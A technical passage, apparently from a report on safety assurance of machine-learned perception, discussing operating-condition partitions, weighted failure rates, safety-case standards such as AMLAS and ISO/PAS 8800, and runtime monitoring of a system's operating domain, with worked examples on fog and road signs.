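1. Find the distance r. Points with different correct answers should be at least 2r apart. The researchers estimated r as 0.004013 and used cells 0.004 wide, so the square had 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's probability by smoothing the positions of the collected points.
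3. Estimate each cell's failure rate by running the classifier on random points inside it. If a cell contains points with different correct answers, the researchers set its failure rate to 100%.
4. Add up the weighted rates and calculate an upper limit from the uncertainty in both sets of estimates.

The weighted failure rate was 0.49%, while a plain average over the cells gave 0.30%. The weighted figure is higher because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where points are also most common.

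The classifier was wrong on 1.80% of the test data, nearly four times the estimate of 0.49%. The researchers attribute the low cell rates to the classifier's robustness, meaning that its answers rarely change when the input changes a little. But if the test points follow the operational profile, 1.80% is itself an estimate of the failure rate, and the model's upper limit, also 0.49%, is far below it.

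The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the gap. The correct answer for a cell with no collected points is unknown, so the researchers ran the classifier on random points inside the cell and took the majority answer as correct. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell therefore gets a failure rate of zero there.

The researchers state seven assumptions and discuss how each could fail:

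| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The collected data give a good estimate of r | Later data may contain closer pairs with different answers |
| The data follow the operational profile | Developers often balance training data on purpose |
| Each cell has one correct answer | The estimate of r may be too large |
| The network beats random guessing in every cell | In a region where it does worse, the vote picks the wrong answer |
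| Inputs are evenly spread within a cell | Natural changes, such as lighting, have their own distribution |
| Estimates of rates and probabilities are independent | This is hard to justify and mainly keeps the mathematics manageable |
| For images, choosing which cells to test is the main source of uncertainty | The other estimates may also be poor |

Assuming an even spread within a cell serves the same purpose as the uniformity assumption for weather cells. It is more plausible here because the inputs in a tiny cell differ only slightly.

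Images produce too many cells to handle. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness into just three ranges would give 3⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 375 digits.

The researchers therefore train another network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They estimate the probabilities in this compressed space, convert the points back into images, and test small regions around a random sample of them. Each region takes 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, so 10,000 regions of CIFAR-10 would take about 19 hours.

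For a normally trained MNIST network, the regions had very unequal weights. The weighted failure rate was much lower than the plain average, but its upper limit was loose. The weights for CIFAR-10 were more even, so the weighted rate was closer to the plain average.

The method also showed a trade-off in a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs. Training with deliberately disturbed images can make a network more robust, but it cut the robot's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that such a loss can make the network less reliable overall.

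Dong and colleagues describe their approach as adding test cases around the images developers already have. This gives useful evidence about small disturbances, but if nobody has collected a picture of street art that looks like a bus, there will be no region around it. The open difficulties they list include learning the operational profile from sparse data, finding the correct answers, and sampling the regions fairly. For now, the model works best as a supplement to cells that people can name, because those cells show which images are missing.

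### From a safety target to a required detection rate

A failure rate is only useful if developers know what rate they need. Safety engineers first set a limit for the whole system, often by comparing it with existing systems or people. French railway law, for instance, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For an underwater inspection robot, Dong and colleagues suggest matching human divers, but they found little data on how often divers make mistakes.

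Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole, and give each part a share of the limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* extends this allocation to a single image. Its example is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A missing warning has minor consequences because the pilots are also watching, so the limit is one per 1,000 flight hours. Given the fault tree and the number of signs per flight, the learned component may miss a sign in at most one in 5,000 taxi operations (0.02%).

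The camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the component reports a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses the sign when the network fails on 7 or more. If q is the chance of failing on one image and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is:

P = Σ C(12, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 0.02% when q is about 12.4%. The paper sets the requirement for q at 10%, which gives a P of 0.005%. So a network that misses one image in ten could be good enough for a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

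The requirement has to hold in each cell, however, because P rises much faster than q. Suppose one approach in six happens in rain, and the images are independent within each kind of weather:

| Weather | Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8% | 0.001% |
| Rain | 20% | 0.39% |
| Average | 10% | 0.066% |

The average of 10% meets the requirement for images, but the component misses more than three times as many signs as the limit allows, and nearly all of these misses occur in rain. Developers should convert the image rate into a sign rate within each cell before applying the weights.

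Even within a cell, 12 pictures of the same sign are not independent, because they share the same light, dirt and background. In the extreme case, the network would detect each sign in all 12 images or in none, and a 10% miss rate for images would become a 10% miss rate for signs, which is 500 times the limit.

The paper states that real camera sequences break the independence assumption. It argues that the formula can still be used to set requirements, but not to check whether they are met. This is reasonable, but it means that the image requirement cannot support the safety claim without further tests on real sequences.

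The paper also calculates that measuring the image rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% probability takes 26,393 independent images, a cautious figure that other statistical methods could reduce. Checking the sign limit directly takes fewer but much more expensive tests. By the zero-failure formula, the component would have to report the sign in all of 14,978 independent approaches. Those approaches would have to follow the operational profile, with the right share in rain, and they would support only a claim about missed signs. The paper leaves false alarms to future work and warns that omitting them makes its requirements too optimistic.

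## Writing the safety argument and keeping it true in use

A failure rate holds only for the conditions in which developers measured it. A safety case therefore has to state those conditions, justify how developers divided them, and explain how the system will detect that it has left them.

### Where the partition enters a safety case

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. Developers support it with smaller claims, each backed by evidence. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The partition affects four parts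 of the argument:

| Part | What developers supply | Role of the partition |
|---|---|---|
| Stated context | A description of the operating environment | Sets the outer boundary of the cells |
| Data requirements | The conditions that the data must include | Lists the cells |
| Test evidence | Results on data hidden from the development team | Gives a failure rate for each cell |
| Monitoring | Checks that the assumptions still hold, and a safe response if they do not | Shows when the system has left the tested cells |

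In one AMLAS example, a network sorts road signs into 43 classes. Its developers list seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion. Combined with the sign classes, these make 16,856 combinations. A check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers can rarely fill every gap, but developers must explain why the remaining gaps are not a problem. Anyone who divides a continuous variable into levels must also justify the levels, and split tests are good evidence.

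For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Hawkins (2025) applies it to a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. He describes the input space both as an ODD in human terms and as the format and characteristics of the images. If the detector meets its requirements in only part of that space, its developers must tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can restrict where it operates.

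UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is less prescriptive. Developers must argue credibly that the sensors they chose will detect relevant objects throughout the ODD, but UL explains that the standard does not require particular sensors or a fixed number of test miles. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) says these should show whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. For a partition, one useful indicator would be the share of encounters in each cell.

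### One claim about fog, written three ways

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle, and the developers must make a claim about how well it detects pedestrians in fog. For pedestrians up to 40 m away, the detector's true miss rate is 1% when visibility is 500 to 1,000 m, 4% when it is 200 to 500 m, and far higher below 200 m. The developers do not know these rates.

With a category, the claim could be: "In light fog, the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians within 40 m."

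| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell light fog from dense fog | Agreement between labellers, checked against measured visibility | Labellers often call dense fog light |
| The detector misses at most 2% in the tests | Enough independent encounters labelled "light fog" | A higher miss rate |
| The tests represent light fog in the town | Split tests showing a uniform miss rate, or records showing the same mix of conditions | Misses are concentrated in the thicker part of the category, which is more common in the town |

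Suppose 80% of the test encounters happen at 500 to 1,000 m and the rest at 200 to 500 m. The detector misses 1.6% of them, so the claim appears true. But if the two ranges are equally common in the town, the detector would miss 2.5% of encounters there and the claim would be false, even though every encounter fits the label.

With visibility in metres, the claim could be: "The detector misses at most 1.5% of pedestrians within 40 m when visibility is 500 to 1,000 m, and at most 5% when it is 200 to 500 m."

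| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The visibility readings are right | Calibration records, and one definition of visibility throughout | The sensor reads too high, or misses a fog bank ahead |
| The detector meets the limit in each range | Enough independent encounters in both ranges | A higher miss rate in either one |
| No other variable matters much within a range | Split tests on distance, lighting and clothing | At night, headlights light up the fog and the detector misses 15% at the same visibility |

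A foggier winter does not defeat this claim, provided that the situations within each range stay similar. But the claim doesn't tell the town how many pedestrians the shuttle will miss in a year. For that, the developers need a distribution: "Over a year of operation in fog, with the town's distribution of visibility, the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians within 40 m." They calculate the rate as:

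F = ∫ p(v) f(v) dv

Here f(v) is the miss rate at visibility v, and p(v) is how concentrated encounters in fog are around that visibility. The formula is the weighted sum with infinitely narrow cells.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| p(v) is right for encounters in service | Visibility recorded at each encounter, or weather records corrected for how many people are out | A foggier winter raises the rate from 1.6% to 2.5% |
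| f(v) is right at every visibility | Tests across the range, with some results held back to check the fitted curve | Misses rise sharply between two tested visibilities |
| Other conditions accompany fog in the same way in tests and in service | Joint records of visibility, distance and lighting | The tests took place at midday, but the town's fog comes before dawn |

Even if this claim is true, a pedestrian out on a morning with 300 m visibility faces a 4% chance of being missed, so the yearly average is poor evidence about the risk that morning.

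Supporting a claim this close to the true rate also takes a lot of testing. By the zero-failure formula, 149 encounters without a miss would support a limit of 2% with 95% confidence, but a detector that misses 1.6% has only a 9% chance of completing 149 encounters without a miss. To have an 80% chance of supporting the limit at the same confidence, the developers would need about 7,000 independent encounters.

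### Joining categories to measurements

Developers can combine these approaches by using categories to state when the shuttle may run, and visibility in metres to test and monitor it. The operating rules might forbid running in "dense fog", which the engineers define as visibility below 200 m. AMLAS has a similar example, in which a pedestrian detector may work only in daylight. The car measures the light and returns control to the driver when the light falls below a defined level.

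The definition is then part of the safety argument and needs its own evidence. A sensor that reads 20% too high shows 200 m when the real visibility is 167 m. The developers must either test the detector down to 167 m or stop the shuttle when the sensor reads 240 m. They must also choose how long to average the readings. A one-minute average avoids needless stops, but a shuttle at 50 km/h travels 833 m in that time and could be deep inside a fog bank before the average reflects it.

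Hawkins's stop-sign example shows how easy it is to omit this evidence. The robustness requirement covers four levels of fog: none, low, medium and high. The tests use artificial haze in place of fog, and the chosen model reaches the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. But the example includes no conversion between the two scales. The model meets the requirement if "high" fog corresponds to a haze of 0.4, but not if it corresponds to 0.7.

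The example also sets a goal of spotting stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, which would require measuring drivers' performance on the same scale. Hawkins presents the case as one pass through an iterative process and notes that the findings might lead engineers to limit operation to a certain level of fog. They could enforce such a limit only after converting it into something the vehicle can measure.

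### Knowing which cell the system is in

A system that works only in certain conditions needs a plan for leaving them. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, therefore require separate claims for safety inside and outside the defined operating context. Developers must show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and follows a low-risk strategy beyond it. The standard lists of conditions give little help with recognising the boundary. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the final draft of ISO 34503, explicitly excludes requirements for monitoring the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD).

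The most direct method is a separate sensor, such as a light meter or a visibility sensor. It does not depend on the network, and its readings can use the same units as the tests. However, it measures conditions only where it is mounted, and the camera needs to see clearly along the road ahead.

A system can also estimate conditions from the camera image. In Hawkins's example, the software that prepares images for the network can reject any that are too dark or noisy or that show signs of camera damage, and trigger a safe state. This checks the same images the network receives, but one fault can affect both the network and the check. For instance, dirt that lowers the contrast might look like fog.

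Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs that differ from the training data, without having to name the operating condition that produced them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) argues that safety requirements for automotive perception should make such a detector mandatory. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use traffic signs to distinguish several cases it may need to detect. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car made for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it because the training data contained too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of the training settings.

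Checking whether an input is unusual for the network is therefore different from checking whether the shuttle is outside its ODD. If the network was trained on many images of dense fog, an out-of-distribution detector may not flag dense fog, and the shuttle could keep running in conditions that its rules forbid. A visibility sensor would catch the fog but not an unfamiliar sign on a clear day, so the shuttle needs both kinds of check.

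### When the system cannot measure the variable

Some variables that matter in tests are impossible to monitor on board. The tests with reflective strips suggest that clothing belongs in some partitions, but a car cannot check what a pedestrian is wearing until it has detected the pedestrian. Likewise, the system cannot enforce a rule that the detector may be used only for pedestrians within 40 m if it doesn't know that someone is 60 m away.

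Developers can still use such a variable to estimate an overall failure rate if they know how often each value occurs. To limit the risk in each situation, they have to assume the worst value or control something else. For distance, they could cap the shuttle's speed so that it can always stop within 40 m. For a weather variable, the operator could rely on roadside instruments and suspend the service if the instruments stop sending data.

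### The monitor's own operating domain

A monitor, too, works well only in certain conditions. A program that estimates visibility from daytime images may fail at night, and heavy rain may cause a fog sensor to give wrong readings. The same applies to monitors based on a network's uncertainty estimates. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes a good uncertainty estimate as an implicit description of where the network works properly. It recommends testing such estimates especially on transitions to unfamiliar or safety-critical situations, which ordinary performance tests may hardly cover.

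The failure rate should also include the monitor's errors. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in dense fog, where the detector misses 20% of pedestrians, and the monitor recognises dense fog 95% of the time. The remaining risk from dense fog is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20, or one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. But if the monitor fails to recognise dense fog only at night, when the detector misses 60% of pedestrians in such fog, the risk is three in 10,000, and multiplying the two average rates understates it by a factor of three.

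If the monitor wrongly reports dense fog in 1% of encounters without it, slightly more than half of its stops will be unnecessary. The operator may then be tempted to raise the threshold for stopping, which would invalidate the evidence based on the original one.

### Calculating confidence from current conditions

Some researchers want a system to calculate how far its safety evidence applies at each moment. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a method for this and apply it to a car that parks itself:

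1. Engineers list the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each one depends on.
2. They trace possible causes of a collision in a fault tree and attach measurable conditions to them, such as visibility in metres and illumination in lux.
3. They convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, which also takes in evidence about the training data, the detector's uncertainty and the tests.
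4. While the car is moving, the Bayesian network receives the current conditions and calculates the probability that the detector is working properly.

The researchers estimate the detector's uncertainty by running it several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. Experts supply the initial probabilities for the Bayesian network, and engineers can update them using simulations.

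The method links the ODD to the safety case more closely than a simple limit does, but several steps need more evidence. One fog cell covers visibility from 60 to 244 m, and a pedestrian 40 m away keeps about 7% of the original contrast when visibility is 60 m and 53% when it is 244 m. The method measures data completeness as the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so a data set of 10,000 images could score 90% with 9,000 pictures of the same thin fog. It also multiplies the probabilities of two causes that must occur together, which is wrong if the causes are related, as rain and a slippery road are.

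The researchers also use a decision tree to refine the boundaries from simulated drives. One pair of its rules, for heavy rain and speeds above about 57 km/h, puts visibility of up to 2,615 m inside the ODD and better visibility outside it. This is the reverse of what you would expect, so an engineer should check such rules before a car relies on them.

The researchers demonstrated the method in the driving simulator CARLA, where a script changed the weather and the Bayesian network produced confidence scores. They did not compare the scores with how often the detector failed. Until someone makes that comparison, a score of 90% cannot be used as a 10% failure rate in the weighted sum.

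### Choosing a response for each kind of data

The right response to an unexpected event in service depends on why it was unexpected. Kaakai and colleagues sort operational data by whether they lie inside or outside the domain and by what makes them unusual. The table applies their categories to the aircraft model for takeoffs between Mach 0 and 0.4, at altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Kind of data | Example | Mitigation |
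|---|---|---|
| Nominal: correct data well inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | Find regions where the model does poorly, watch for drift, and switch to another function if needed |
| Edge case: one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Monitor extreme values and have a fallback |
| Feasible corner case: several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level | Monitor extreme values and have a fallback |
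| Outlier: outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | Keep the data from the model, use another function, and review whether the domain is too small |
| Inlier: wrong data that look normal | A scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 | Compare the value with an independent source |
| Novelty: apparently inside the domain, but only because a parameter is missing | Takeoff in unusually warm air, if the domain does not include temperature | Search for missing parameters during development, and check outputs for impossible values |

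An input's category depends on which part of the system receives it. For example, Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component around it.

Inliers and novelty are the hardest to catch in service. If the shuttle's software received a visibility of 200 feet and treated it as 200 m, the reading would pass a check against the 200 m limit even though the real visibility was 61 m. With novelty, there may be no reading to check. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if developers could detect the missing feature in service, they would already have made it part of the domain. Monitoring therefore cannot replace the search for missing variables during development.

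### Tracing the domain to the data

An assessor should be able to trace any condition in the ODD to the images that represent it, and any image to the condition it belongs to. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's 2026 doctoral project, proposes a formal way to do this. Developers describe the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's motion, the motion of others around it and the environment. They remove scenarios that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway, and link each remaining scenario to the data that show it.

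These links let developers check whether every scenario has enough data and whether the data represent the ODD without bias. Developers can then collect what is missing and remove what they do not need. They should keep the removed images that lie outside the ODD, because the monitor needs examples of conditions it has to reject. Rabe has not yet evaluated the method on existing driving datasets, so its effect on performance is unknown.

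The links are only as good as the information stored with each image. For the shuttle, this would include the visibility and how it was defined, the distance to each pedestrian, the camera and its settings, and the drive the image came from. It should also include how the developers used the image, so that nobody later puts a training image into the final test.

Counting the links can also show that a requirement is unrealistic. Hawkins's stop-sign example has six features with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, the total is 74,304, but the original data set has only about 52,000 images. Even if every image showed a different combination, many combinations would have no image, and the developers would have to rule them out or create artificial images.

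### Changes that reopen the argument

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the AMLAS deployment process every time they update the component. Good traceability helps them see which earlier evidence still applies:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Failure rates, uniformity within cells, monitors based on the network | How often conditions occur, calibration of separate sensors |
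| New camera | Failure rates, conversion from conditions to images, monitors based on images | How often weather conditions occur |
| New place | How often conditions occur, the mix within each cell, the list of variables | Failure rates in cells whose contents are shown to match |

The stop-sign example includes two of these changes. The images came from Germany, but the vehicle will drive in the United Kingdom with a different camera. Hawkins accepts the camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. This is a reasonable starting point, but testing both cameras on the same scenes would be stronger evidence. For the new country, the developers remove images of signs not used on British roads. Removing images does not add British signs that don't exist in Germany, or show whether it matters that British signs usually stand on the left.

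Operating conditions can also change while the system stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of more rain or fog than the developers anticipated, and recommend deciding before deployment how to respond to each alert, assess its impact and correct the cause. Suppose the shuttle's safety case assumes that 1% of encounters happen in dense fog, and the operator records 130 in the first 10,000 instead of the expected 100. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the encounters were independent, but all 130 may have come from three foggy mornings. The operator should therefore compare the number of foggy mornings with several years of weather records before concluding that the town has become foggier.
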